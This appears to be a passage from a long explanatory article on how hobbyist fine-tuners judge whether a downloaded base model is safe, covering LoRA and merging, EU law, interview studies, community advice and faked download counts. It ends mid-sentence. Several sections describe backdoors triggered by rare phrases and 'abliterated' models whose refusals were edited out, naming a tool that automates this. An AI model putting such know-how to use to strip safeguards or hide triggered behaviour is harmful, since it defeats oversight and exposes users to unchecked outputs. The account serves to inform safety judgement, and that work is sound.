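# How people who fine-tune AI models on their own judge whether a base model is safe

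## What a fine-tuner inherits from a base model

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller dataset to change its style, its knowledge or the task it performs. The fine-tuner starts from a base model that somebody else released, such as a company's model or another hobbyist's modified version of one. Independent fine-tuners work without an employer's rules, reviewers or list of approved models. They decide for themselves whether a downloaded model is safe to build on, usually based on community advice, download counts, a few test prompts and published test scores.

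There is little direct evidence about people who fine-tune models on their own. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 makers of image models living in the United States, all of whom had built new models by retraining an existing one. Seventeen had other full-time jobs and two worked as freelancers.

### From pre-training to a hobbyist's model

A model consists of a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. The weights are set during pre-training. A language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. Image models of the Stable Diffusion type learn to remove noise from captioned pictures instead. The finished weights contain whatever the model picked up in training, such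 as grammar, facts, drawing styles, prejudices and some memorised passages. Anyone who downloads the weights gets all of this, but usually not the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Most developers therefore train it again, on example conversations and ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and declines some of them. This training changes the same weights and adds no separate safety component. A fine-tuner therefore inherits refusals only as tendencies, and further training can weaken them, intentionally or not. Some people remove refusals on purpose by editing the weights, and the result is called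 an abliterated model. In late October 2026, four of the thirty names on the first page of trending models at Hugging Face's *Models* contained "uncensored" or "abliterated". A fine-tuner does not inherit any filters that a company runs around its own online service, because those stay on the company's servers.

People usually release a model by uploading its weights to a model hub, a site for publishing and downloading models. Hugging Face is the largest, and Civitai specialises in image generation. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) explains that each model on Hugging Face has its own Git repository, a folder that keeps a history of changes to its files. The publisher can add a model card describing the model's origin, data, uses and limits, and can tag the model with details such as its licence and parent model. Someone who downloads the model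 to fine-tune it gets the weights and whatever the publisher chose to write about them.

One of the creators whom Kang and colleagues interviewed wanted pictures of *hanbok*, Korean traditional dress, but the base model, Stable Diffusion XL, returned kimonos or something unrelated. He collected pictures of hanbok, labelled each by hand and trained the model on them. The change he wanted was narrow, and his fine-tuned model inherited everything else the base model could draw.

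The mathematics shows why. Let W be one of the tables of weights inside a model. Full fine-tuning produces a new table W + ΔW and may alter every entry. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W fixed and trains only a correction, which it builds by multiplying two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, which is less than 1% of that. The memory this saves is a large part of why one person can train a model on one graphics card. The whole base model is also still present in the result. The correction can change how the model behaves on inputs like the new training examples. On other inputs, the model will often behave roughly as it did before, though fine-tuning can also have side effects well outside its subject.

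Merging needs no training. In its simplest form, the maker takes a weighted average of two models with the same internal structure, W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, and publishes the result. A merge inherits from both parents, but the proportions are hard to interpret, since giving one model half the weight in the average does not mean keeping half of its refusals. People also publish quantised copies, which store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware.

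### The size and depth of the family trees

Hugging Face hosted over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), and its own counter showed 3,192,960 in late October 2026. The number derived from other models is harder to determine, because a model is linked to its parent only if the uploader recorded the link. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the recorded links among 1.86 million models and counted 191,072 between a fine-tuned model and its parent, or about one for every ten models. The true share of derivatives must be higher, since that count omits LoRA add-ons, merges, quantised copies and all derivatives whose uploaders recorded no parent.

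Most recorded lines of descent are short. Laufer and colleagues found 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. By simple division, about a fifth of fine-tuned models come from a model that was itself a fine-tune, and about one in seventeen has at least two earlier fine-tunes above it. The tree under granite-3.1, an IBM language model, went deeper, with 147 models across five generations. Eighteen descended directly from IBM's release (five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies), and only two of those had descendants. Somebody who picks a model from the bottom of that tree depends on the work of several strangers as well as IBM's.

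A model's weights pass nearly complete from parent to derivative, but its documentation gets shorter. On average, a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated".

Much fine-tuning starts from a few model families. *The ATOM Report* (2026) treats about 1,500 mainline open language models as the foundation of the ecosystem. The largest family is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gave a figure of 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day. By the end of November the number had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the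 autumn report. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. These figures evidently use different definitions of a derivative, so reading them as one growth curve would be unwise.

Hugging Face reports that the share of downloads going to models from independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Much of that share was for quantised and adapted versions of other people's models. The third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-train copies. A fine-tuner who thinks of a project as "built on Qwen" may therefore have downloaded the weights from an intermediary.

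### Five questions inside "is it safe?"

Someone who asks whether a base model is safe may mean any of five things, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others.

1. Is the file safe to load? Some formats for storing weights, notably Python's pickle format, can contain program code that runs when a user opens the file. This is malware of the ordinary sort. Formats such as safetensors, which store only the numbers and a description of them, close off that route.
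2. Is the visible behaviour acceptable? This concerns what the model produces in normal use, including how it responds to harmful requests. The answer depends on the project: a writer of horror fiction and a maker of homework helpers will want different things from the same model.
3. Was the training data lawful and clean? The data may have included copyrighted work, private information or illegal images, or material that somebody planted to corrupt the result.
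4. Does the model match the description on its page? The publisher may have named the wrong parent, left out a merge, or uploaded an altered copy under a familiar name.
5. Does the model hide behaviour that ordinary use will not show? The standard example is a backdoor, which is behaviour deliberately trained into a model that appears only when a particular word, date or other trigger is present.

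A base model can easily be safe in one of these respects but not in another. A safetensors file can hold the weights of a backdoored model. A carefully documented image model may have been trained on pictures that its maker had no right to use. An accurately labeled abliterated model will still answer requests that the original model refused.

A fine-tuner can leave behind malicious code in a pickle file by extracting the weights safely and saving them in a numbers-only format. Unwanted trained behaviour can't be separated this way because it is stored in the same weights that make the model useful. A fine-tuner who wants the model's abilities has to take that behaviour too, and hope that any further training removes it.

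### What an organisation would supply

A company with mature procedures divides these questions among several people. It may keep an approved list so that staff start only from models that somebody has already examined. A security team checks the files and the account that published them. Lawyers read the licence and ask about the training data. A red team deliberately attacks the model to find its failures. One named person signs off on the decision and is accountable for it. Companies vary a good deal in how much of this they do. Doing all of it makes somebody responsible for asking each question, but would not guarantee finding a well-made backdoor.

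Independent fine-tuners have none of this. Kang and colleagues define individual creators partly as people who have no formal affiliation with or contractual duty to a technology company, and who learn from public tutorials and community documentation. One interviewee said that, without guidance from an organisation, safety work tends to look time-consuming and optional. Seven interviewees doubted that they could vouch for their own models, mainly because they could not tell how responsibility was divided between the base model, their own work and the eventual users.

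### What EU law asks of someone who modifies a model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on only some fine-tuners. The duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one capable of a wide range of tasks. Someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one, and in 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when that happens. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modifier will generally count as a provider if the modification used more than one third of the computation that went into training the original. This threshold applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that further training by the original provider remains part of the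 same model's lifecycle.

A hobbyist's fine-tuning falls far below that threshold. A common approximation puts training computation at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments, or tokens, that the model processes. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the threshold is one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Full fine-tuning of the same model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold.

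Fine-tuners often do not know how much computation the original model took to train. If they cannot estimate it either, the law firm Freshfields explains, fixed figures replace the ratio: one third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. These figures are a fallback, although the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents them as the main rule. For scale, PPC Land reports that the guidelines' examples, small models with 600 million to 3.8 billion weights, took 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train.

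Anyone who did cross the threshold would need technical documentation, a summary of training data and a copyright policy, each covering only the modification. But anyone who did so by modifying a systemic-risk model would take on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April 2026 and described modifiers who become providers as exceptional.

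However, computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, agrees that few current modifications should reach the threshold, but it reports first-hand cases of institutions materially altering an open model's capabilities by fine-tuning on fairly small datasets. Removing a model's refusals can also take very little computation. Because the ratio is only indicative, a drastic change made with little computation could in principle still meet the legal test, though a regulator seems unlikely to pursue a hobbyist over one.

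Licences apply to fine-tuners at any scale and are a more likely source of trouble. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the licence changed in about 15% of cases, most often from restrictive terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement, and it forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots. When the licence on a Gemma descendant changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such conditions. A fine-tuner who checks only the licence listed for the immediate parent may therefore be breaking terms that an earlier publisher set and a later one dropped.

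## How people working alone choose a base model

Most of the direct evidence on how independent fine-tuners pick a base model comes from interviews that Kang and colleagues published in February 2026. They interviewed each of the 19 image-model makers over Zoom for 75 to 90 minutes. They asked each person to describe the whole process of making a model, then showed them a set of platform rules and asked how they would follow the rules. They used the answers to make a table of the creators' workflow, which has six stages, from the first idea to what happens after release.

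Creators choose a base model in the fourth stage, usually after settling on a subject and collecting and cleaning their training pictures. Kang and colleagues note that creators may repeat, shorten or skip any stage. Some test candidate models to see whether they generate images that could harm the creator. They also read a model's licence and instructions, including the model card and any disclaimers from earlier creators, and the marketplace's rules. Some take a model that members of their community recommend, or copy the methods in a tutorial video. The table doesn't show how many of the 19 creators did each of these things.

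Trying a model out shows the fine-tuner some of its visible behaviour, and reading the licence helps with legal questions. A recommendation could cover anything the person making it has checked. None of the steps in the table would reliably catch a backdoor or a false claim about which models a model was derived from, and none involves checking the file format before loading the model. But the researchers were mainly interested in misuse, originality and ownership, so the fine-tuners may have taken precautions they had no reason to mention.

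The creators chose base models largely for the kinds of pictures they wanted to make rather than for safety, and 12 of them asked their communities for feedback on how to get those pictures. One described combining a model that is good at lighting effects with another that produces high-resolution images. Three who hoped to own their work outright sometimes trained Stable Diffusion XL on their own machines to depend on as few other people as possible. They did this for copyright reasons, but it probably also meant their starting model had fewer unknown modifications.

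### Trying out other people's models

Two of the creators described testing other people's models before using them. One was P10 (the researchers identify participants by number), the computer science student who made the hanbok model. Before he began his own work, he tried specific prompts on several models hosted by other creators and used the results to pick the safer ones. The published account does not include his prompts or his criteria for safety, so readers cannot repeat his test.

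The other was P2, who works in graphics and makes new models by remixing existing ones. She told the interviewers there were "no authentic models" on Civitai, because every model there derives from others. She occasionally found that a model she was remixing produced harmful images. She worried that people who used her models would unexpectedly see such images, so she began testing other creators' models before adding them to her work.

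Kang and colleagues doubt that this kind of testing is enough. They argue that community tips and personal rules of thumb do not clearly ensure that a creator starts from a safe model, and that no platform has an official guideline for completely removing harmful elements. Their doubt is untested, because nobody checked whether the models P10 chose were safer than the ones he passed over.

The argument is convincing about absolute safety. A model that behaves well on one person's prompts may behave badly on others, and a few ordinary prompts are unlikely to set off a backdoor. But P10 was choosing among several candidates, so he only needed to find out which ones were worse. If a model returns sexualised pictures for an ordinary prompt about clothes, he has a good reason to avoid it, however few prompts he has tried.

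Creators also tested their models during fine-tuning with lists of forbidden words and prompts that users were likely to type, then adjusted the models based on the results. This is useful, but a fault first found this way could come from either the base model or the creator's own pictures. Creators could tell which by running the same prompts on the base model before fine-tuning.

Time is also an obstacle. P4, an interface designer who makes memes of football players as a hobby, said that safety work starts to seem time-consuming and optional. Hobbyists have no deadline or employer's rule that requires them to test.

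A creator's audience may even prefer a less careful choice of base model. P9, an engineer who makes superhero characters, said that people often want sexually or politically offensive images, and that creators make models for them to get attention. He summed up the attitude as "ethics are boring". A creator with such an audience might well look for a base model that readily generates offensive images.

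### Platform rules as the creators read them

The guideline that interviewers showed participants followed Civitai's safety rules. It listed prohibited models, such as those for certain depictions of minors or real people. It also included recommendations, such as leaving out pictures of minors when training a model that can generate sexual content.

The creators broadly supported the bans. All 19 said that models for making child sexual abuse images or realistic pictures of identifiable people could cause further harm once released, and 12 agreed that platforms must act firmly against models capable of serious harm. But they found the practical advice vague, and wanted to know which images they could use for training and how to apply the rules in their own work. Kang and colleagues cite "Take care not to include" as wording that creators could interpret differently. P4, who trains on pictures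 of real players, thought that a ban on models of real people could catch jokes that nobody would take as hateful.

Even a precise version of this guideline would have helped little with choosing a base model. Kang and colleagues point out that it covered only the training and evaluation of a creator's own model. A creator could follow it fully and still start from a model that someone else had trained on prohibited pictures. The researchers recommend that platforms publish examples of prohibited content, and prompts and checklists for auditing models. Creators could presumably run the same prompts on a base model before training, although nobody in the study tried this.

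Four creators put their own communities' rules ahead of the marketplaces' rules. Community rules mostly concern credit and copying. A private group may, for example, remove a member who replicates someone else's model. Communities do much less about harmful content. P3 said that creators did not strictly enforce rules against explicitly harmful models unless the harm directly affected members.

### Whom the interviews cover

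Kang and colleagues did not record which base models people used, or whether these were company releases or other hobbyists' derivatives. This is a serious gap because people who fine-tune the original release of Stable Diffusion XL face different risks from people who start with an anonymous merge, and the interviews cannot show whether the two groups take different precautions.

All the participants make image models and live in the United States, and 15 of the 19 are men. The researchers found them through model marketplaces and social media, contacted some highly active creators directly, and asked participants to pass the invitation on. The sample includes no one who fine-tunes models but never shares them.

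The accounts are also self-reported. In pilot interviews, the researchers noticed signs that people were giving socially acceptable answers about responsible development, so in the main study they first mentioned common public concerns and then asked whether any had come up in the person's own work. This may have made it easier to admit problems, but it also showed participants which problems the interviewers had in mind.

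It is also unclear how far the findings apply to language models. A person can look over dozens of pictures in a minute, and a disturbing one will usually stand out. Reading dozens of long answers takes much longer, and a false or subtly biased passage is easier to miss. A hobbyist with a language model may therefore learn less from an evening of testing than P10 did.

### Developers who work for companies

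Researchers have studied professional developers in more detail. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on pre-trained models, surveyed 86 more, and analysed 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems. Fifteen of the interviewees worked in organisations, from small firms to large ones, and the survey was open only to people with jobs in information technology. Most participants therefore had colleagues or an employer to turn to, unlike independent fine-tuners.

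When asked directly, 96% of survey respondents rated checking the content of pre-training data as very or extremely important. Only five of the 16 interviewees raised the subject as a concern without being prompted. Three said they examined the content of datasets, which could mean reading a sample or only the published description. Five reviewed information about the model itself, from sources such as research papers and benchmarks. One suggested inspecting the stored weights and loading scripts for malicious code, and recommended the safetensors format.

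Trusting somebody else was more common. Eight of the 16 people trusted the companies behind the models to have acted safely, often because of their reputations. Four relied on outside resources such as popular models, libraries and datasets.

These figures are only weak evidence that developers neglect something they claim to value. The 96% and the three out of 16 come from different groups of people. The interview counts also cover only what people brought up in about an hour, and someone who did not mention examining a dataset may still have done so. The survey could have settled the matter, but when Gao and colleagues asked respondents how often they followed each practice, they included only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. This excluded examining datasets and reviewing model information.

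Gao and colleagues' conclusion about model selection is still plausible. They argue that developers pay too little attention to risks when they choose a model and put more effort into testing later. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described such testing, some of it quite informal. One developer picked questions at random and checked whether the model's answers were safe. The developer also complained that there is no metric for deciding whether a model is "safe enough". If testing this late reveals a problem with the base model, developers may have to pick another one and repeat the fine-tuning.

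One practical reason for the imbalance is that developers can always test a model's answers but often cannot examine its pre-training data, because the publisher has not released it. The survey respondents rated poor documentation 4.26 out of 5 as a challenge, tied with a lack of staff for the highest score. The incident database is little help in judging how often pre-training data causes failures. Only four of its 874 cases involved pre-training data, but it mostly contains failures that users notice, and a user who gets a biased answer usually can't tell whether the pre-training data caused it.

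Developers also relied on well-known companies before the current generation of chat models. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had contributed models to Hugging Face. All 12 worked for technology companies, seven of them at small ones. The site's most popular architecture at the time was BERT, an early Google language model.

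These developers commonly took models from companies such as Google and Meta, reasoning that "the datasets are carefully cleaned" and the models are easy to fine-tune. Unless a company publishes its data, outsiders cannot check the cleaning. Most of the 12 developers also considered popularity, which they saw as a sign that the community trusted a model. They valued ease of use and did not want to spend much time working out other people's scripts. After narrowing their options, they would download a few models, fine-tune them and compare the results.

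They were mostly trying to find out whether a model would work. Ten of the 12 mentioned missing information, and nine mentioned models that didn't perform as the publisher had claimed. Only three mentioned security or privacy risks. This was a small group of experienced professionals, and Jiang and colleagues had approached the people who had contributed the most models, so the group's habits may not be typical even of that period.

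Larger organisations spread the decision over more people. For *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 practitioners, including data scientists, product managers and members of legal and risk teams, in 10 organisations that develop, deploy or use language models. Many described review boards and working groups that organisations were slowly setting up to handle the risks. A developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues said that the legal or compliance team gets a say when the work involves sensitive customer data, and "if they say no, I just stop".

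However, involving more people does not guarantee more checking. Some organisations told Balayn and colleagues that they trusted a supplier's language models because they had trusted its earlier machine-learning systems. One participant said people tend to assume that a difficulty is "someone else's problem down the line". Balayn and colleagues present these findings as preliminary because they had not finished analysing the interviews. Organisations can at least record why they chose a particular model, which one of Gao and colleagues' interviewees said their company's audits require. Someone can then use that record to reconsider the choice when a problem appears.

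### Hobbyists who use language models

Research on hobbyists who adapt language models is mostly indirect. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and customise language models on their own hardware. The discussions date from March 2023 to January 2025, so the study does not cover models released since. The forum's members include industry practitioners as well as enthusiasts and casual users.

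Members liked open models because they could keep their data private, experiment freely and avoid depending on an unstable online service. Some also wanted to get around what they regarded as censorship. The main deterrents were software that takes a long time to learn and the better performance of closed models in some areas. Lee and colleagues do not list harmful training data or hidden behaviour among the main attractions and deterrents. Their absence is only weak evidence about members' views on safety, because the researchers selected discussions about openness, adoption and shared development.

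The wish to avoid censorship complicates the idea of a safe base model. Someone who wants a model that never refuses will count a refusal as a fault, and may choose an abliterated model because it answers everything, but could still care a great deal about malware, privacy or backdoors. Their recommendation is of little use to someone building a homework helper unless each knows what the other means by "safe".

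Some members wanted to see the training data, and would call a model open source only if its publisher released the data and code along with the weights, so that others could rebuild it. Lee and colleagues contrast these "purists" with "pragmatists", who valued any useful release, including weights alone. A fine-tuner who accepts weights alone can choose from many more models but can inspect far less of each one.

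Novelty also affects the choice. Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, cite earlier research which found that developers on Hugging Face engage intensely with a model when it comes out and soon move on to newer ones. A fine-tuner who follows this pattern will often start from a model released only recently, so other users may not have had time to discover its faults.

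Informal testing appears to be very common among users of language models. In a survey for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), 82% of respondents said they had judged a model by trying their own prompts or tasks on it. Most often, they used tasks from their own work and compared different models' answers side by side. They checked whether the answers were correct and useful in practice. P10 tested image models in a similar way, but he was looking for harm. A person who tries only everyday tasks will see harmful behaviour only if those tasks happen to provoke it.

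Written documentation is the other main source of information. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish models on Hugging Face and people who use them. Users' top criteria for choosing a model were documentation (12.6%) and model size (12.3%). Publishers put size first and disclosure of the base model second. When asked for their three main concerns about reusing models, 31.6% of users and 18% of publishers included incomplete or unclear documentation. Licence violations worried 23.2% of users and 14% of publishers. These figures describe publishers and users in general, not specifically people who work alone.

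People who read model cards will often find nothing about safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) collected 6,173 fine-tuned models and add-ons derived from six base models. It filtered their cards by keyword and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge what the remaining cards documented. Its counts add up to 1,234 cards (20%) that documented the training dataset and 483 (8%) that documented any safety-related aim or measure. These percentages are approximate because the judge was a small model and the keyword filter may have removed some informative cards.

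The image-model makers documented their own work in a similar way. Kang and colleagues report that they typically described a model's permitted uses and how to credit its maker, but gave no details of the training process. The researchers also suggest that some creators may omit or distort information about earlier models and data because they want to keep a sense of ownership while avoiding responsibility. Another hobbyist who later picks such a model as a base can learn from its card how to give proper credit, but little about what the weights contain.

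## Community advice and popularity

Independent fine-tuners usually find base models through other people or through popularity counts on a model hub. Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 creators, and 17 relied heavily on communities, 14 of them mainly on Discord, a chat service where anyone can run a private server. Six of the 19 shared their models only with small groups of people they trusted, such as school friends, colleagues and online acquaintances.

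Members of a private group can question the person who recommends a model. But their trust in each other was mostly a belief that others would not copy or misuse their work. This trust sometimes led creators to write less about their models than they would have for a public page, so a model shared through a private server may have very little documentation.

Public forums such as r/LocalLLaMA reach many people, but readers can upvote a post about a model without having used it. A tutorial shows a setup that worked for one person at one time, and viewers who follow it step by step end up with the same base model. People who comment on a model's hub page are more likely to have run it, but they seldom explain how they tested it.

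### What the counters record

Hugging Face displays downloads, likes and a trending list. Developers whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed treated popularity as a sign that the community trusted a model, but a download only records that a person or program requested the files. According to *The ATOM Report*, bots, automated software tests and repeated requests inflate the totals, particularly for small models. The totals also miss some usage, since a company can download a model once and run it for thousands of people. The report nevertheless found that downloads correlate strongly with all the other available usage data. Download counts are therefore a reasonable measure of how widely people use a model, but they don't show whether anyone has examined it.

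Hugging Face account holders can like a model with one click. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes likes as a sign that users appreciate a model's quality or reliability, but adds that people may also like a model for its speed, documentation or novelty. Most models have almost no likes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, started from 967,002 Hugging Face models that were at least six months old and at least 300 mebibytes. Only 66,909 of them, about 7%, had two or more likes.

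Among those 66,909, the rank correlation between likes and monthly downloads was 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Sorting by likes therefore gives a fine-tuner a rather different list from sorting by downloads. Wu and colleagues also found that the most popular tenth of models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers than the bottom 80%. Good documentation may attract users, or publishers with many users may put more effort into it. None of the 31 features compared measured a model's output, so the study doesn't show whether popular models behave better.

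The trending list ranks models by Hugging Face's own score, as Laufer and colleagues note. This score favours recent activity, so new models often appear near the top.

### What communities select for

People recommend models for qualities they notice in use. One user's list on Hugging Face, *Favorite Models*, has a short note beside each entry. The user suggests a compressed copy of one model for computers with more than 64 GB of memory and calls another "Best for complex system prompts" (long sets of standing instructions about how the model should behave). In the same note, the user complains that newer models in that family write too much purple prose. This advice is useful to someone with similar hardware and tastes.

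The image-model creators got similar feedback. Members of their private groups often had business ambitions too, and Kang and colleagues report that these members tended to comment on whether a model would attract its intended audience. Some feedback did involve harm. P1, a hair designer, sometimes showed his models to a community before promoting them, partly to check whether images such as those of Muslim women's hairstyles were religiously appropriate. A group can easily do this better than one person because a member may have knowledge that the creator lacks.

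Few community members can examine more than a model's output. Even an expert usually has no access to the training data, and the weights aren't labeled with what each number does. An experienced person who knows the model's true parent can compare the two sets of weights to find out which tables changed and by how much, but the comparison doesn't reveal everything the changes will do.

Many users also select for willingness to comply, and abliterated models exist to meet that demand.

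### Abliterated models

Counts of abliterated models vary with the definition. The NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) put the number on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. In a talk in late 2025, the AI researcher Stephen Casper reported about 7,000, but he had searched for "uncensored" as well as "abliterated". The "uncensored" category is wider because it also includes models that people fine-tuned to comply.

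10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. A language model sorted the models in a single pass and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the totals are approximate.

Some of these models are very popular. On Ollama, a service for downloading language models and running them at home, an abliterated version of DeepSeek-R1 published by huihui_ai had 672,800 downloads, and the same publisher's abliterated version of Qwen3 had 175,300. On Hugging Face, an uncensored version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B had 437,000 downloads and 789 likes.

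Averages are less informative. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models, with an average of 15,461 downloads and seven likes each. But its list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pre-trained-only model that never had refusals to remove, and that model's 20 million downloads make up about a ninth of the total. Downloads are also heavily concentrated. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found that the top 5% of providers of modified models received over 60% of downloads and the top 20% nearly 86%. Models from the other 80% of providers therefore have few users to test them.

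Someone who recommends an abliterated model normally means that it answers their questions and still writes well. They often don't know who changed the weights. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that produced uncensored models and at least 1,011 that repackaged them, and only 24% of the producers also repackaged models. The name on a download page therefore often belongs to someone who compressed the file but didn't edit the model.

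The best-known repackagers publish too many models to check them much. Three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, takes public requests and runs a partly automated process. Another belongs to a student who has published more than 26,000 models of all kinds. A repackager's good reputation means that the files load and run properly, but it is not a judgement on the editing.

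The original editor may be hard to assess too. Editing a model this way used to take some knowledge of its internals, but a free tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, automated the work. 10a Labs estimates that people published about 89 original uncensored models per month before Heretic's release and about 338 per month afterwards. Publishing an abliterated model is therefore no longer much evidence of skill. For 21% of the originals, the published information did not indicate which technique the editor had used. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper calls working out, for a given model, "who last touched it and what did they do to it" an open research problem.

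The edit can also change behavior that nobody was testing. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested original and abliterated models on predicting whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in a given week. The models never refused this task, so an edit that removed only refusals should not have changed their predictions, but over 21,600 decisions the predictions did change. A user who tries the model on stories and awkward questions has no reason to notice such a shift or mention it in a recommendation.

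### What many testers can find

The argument for community checking is that many people can look for errors. P14, who trains models on 1980s fashion, said that about 50 people comment on his work, so "you have 100 eyes to check the errors for you". P1 and P4 also described peers who found errors and suggested specific fixes.

Suppose each tester has an independent 5% chance of running into a fault. One tester will probably miss it, but the chance that at least one of 50 finds it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the fault appears only in response to a rare phrase, and each tester has a 1 in 10,000 chance of typing that phrase, the chance that any of the 50 finds it is about 0.5%. The 5% and 1 in 10,000 figures are invented, but the example shows how a crowd can be very good at finding ordinary faults and nearly useless at finding a backdoor.

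In *Gemma 4 E4B*, community member DreamFast tested 23 modified versions of that model, most of them abliterated, against Google's original. One version that its publisher described as uncensored answered the same number of harmful requests as the original. Two publishers offered practically identical weights, and neither credited the other. The most popular version had 796,331 downloads, compared with 55,337 for the runner-up, but it was also among the most damaged. It scored 66% on a set of school mathematics problems, down from the original's 87%. DreamFast attributes its popularity to a well-known promoter and to the story that an AI agent had built it.

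These are one hobbyist's results, and nobody appears to have repeated them. DreamFast also reports that about 47% of the graphics-card time went on runs that failed or needed repeating. Some of those runs produced badly wrong figures, which a less patient tester might well have published.

The best-known success of community checking is the Reflection 70B episode of September 2024. Matt Shumer, who ran the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. He described it as a fine-tune of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and published its weights and remarkably high benchmark scores.

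People who downloaded the weights got much worse results. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, could not reproduce the scores. A member of r/LocalLLaMA compared the weights with Meta's releases and reported that they looked like the older Llama 3 with a LoRA applied. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and posted new files, but these did not reach the advertised scores either. He apologised within a week of the announcement. In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, said that an error in the evaluation code had inflated some of the results.

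The outsiders succeeded quickly because Shumer had made precise claims that anyone with enough hardware could test, and because Meta's weights were available for comparison. His announcement had also drawn a large and sceptical audience. An anonymous merge with 40 downloads has none of these advantages. The testers were checking whether the model performed as advertised and matched its description, and a model could pass both tests and still contain harmful behaviour.

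### Manufactured popularity

People can also fake download and like counts. In May 2026 a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The security company HiddenLayer found that the uploader had imitated an OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word, but had added an instruction to run a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

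HiddenLayer concluded that the repository's popularity was almost certainly artificial. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The download figure therefore does not show how many people the attack affected. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

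Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another publisher, anthfu, who two weeks earlier had uploaded six repositories containing a nearly identical malicious program. The repositories had names like those of ordinary hobbyist releases: quantised copies of Qwen models, a merge, and an "uncensored" version of Gemma. Whoever made them evidently expected people to download such models from a stranger.

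A careful user could have avoided this attack by refusing to run the program, because the danger was in the code and not in any trained behaviour. But fake likes would work just as well for a repository containing only altered weights, and a security company would then have no suspicious program to find.

### Advisers and shared blind spots

Genuine advice also has problems. Kang and colleagues found that creators often saw themselves as learners and sought guidance from more experienced members, and they warn that such experts may lack credibility. A member who is skilled at lighting effects, for example, may know nothing about training data. Four creators worried that relying heavily on a community could lead people to neglect their own responsibility for what their models do. Each member may assume that somebody else has checked a model, particularly if it is already popular.

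Agreement among many testers also means less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that n people each give a model a safety score, that their errors are equally large on average, and that any two people's errors have correlation r. If the errors are independent, averaging the scores divides the variance of the error by n. If they are correlated, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

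where σ² is the variance of one person's error. The group is then only as accurate as a smaller number of independent testers:

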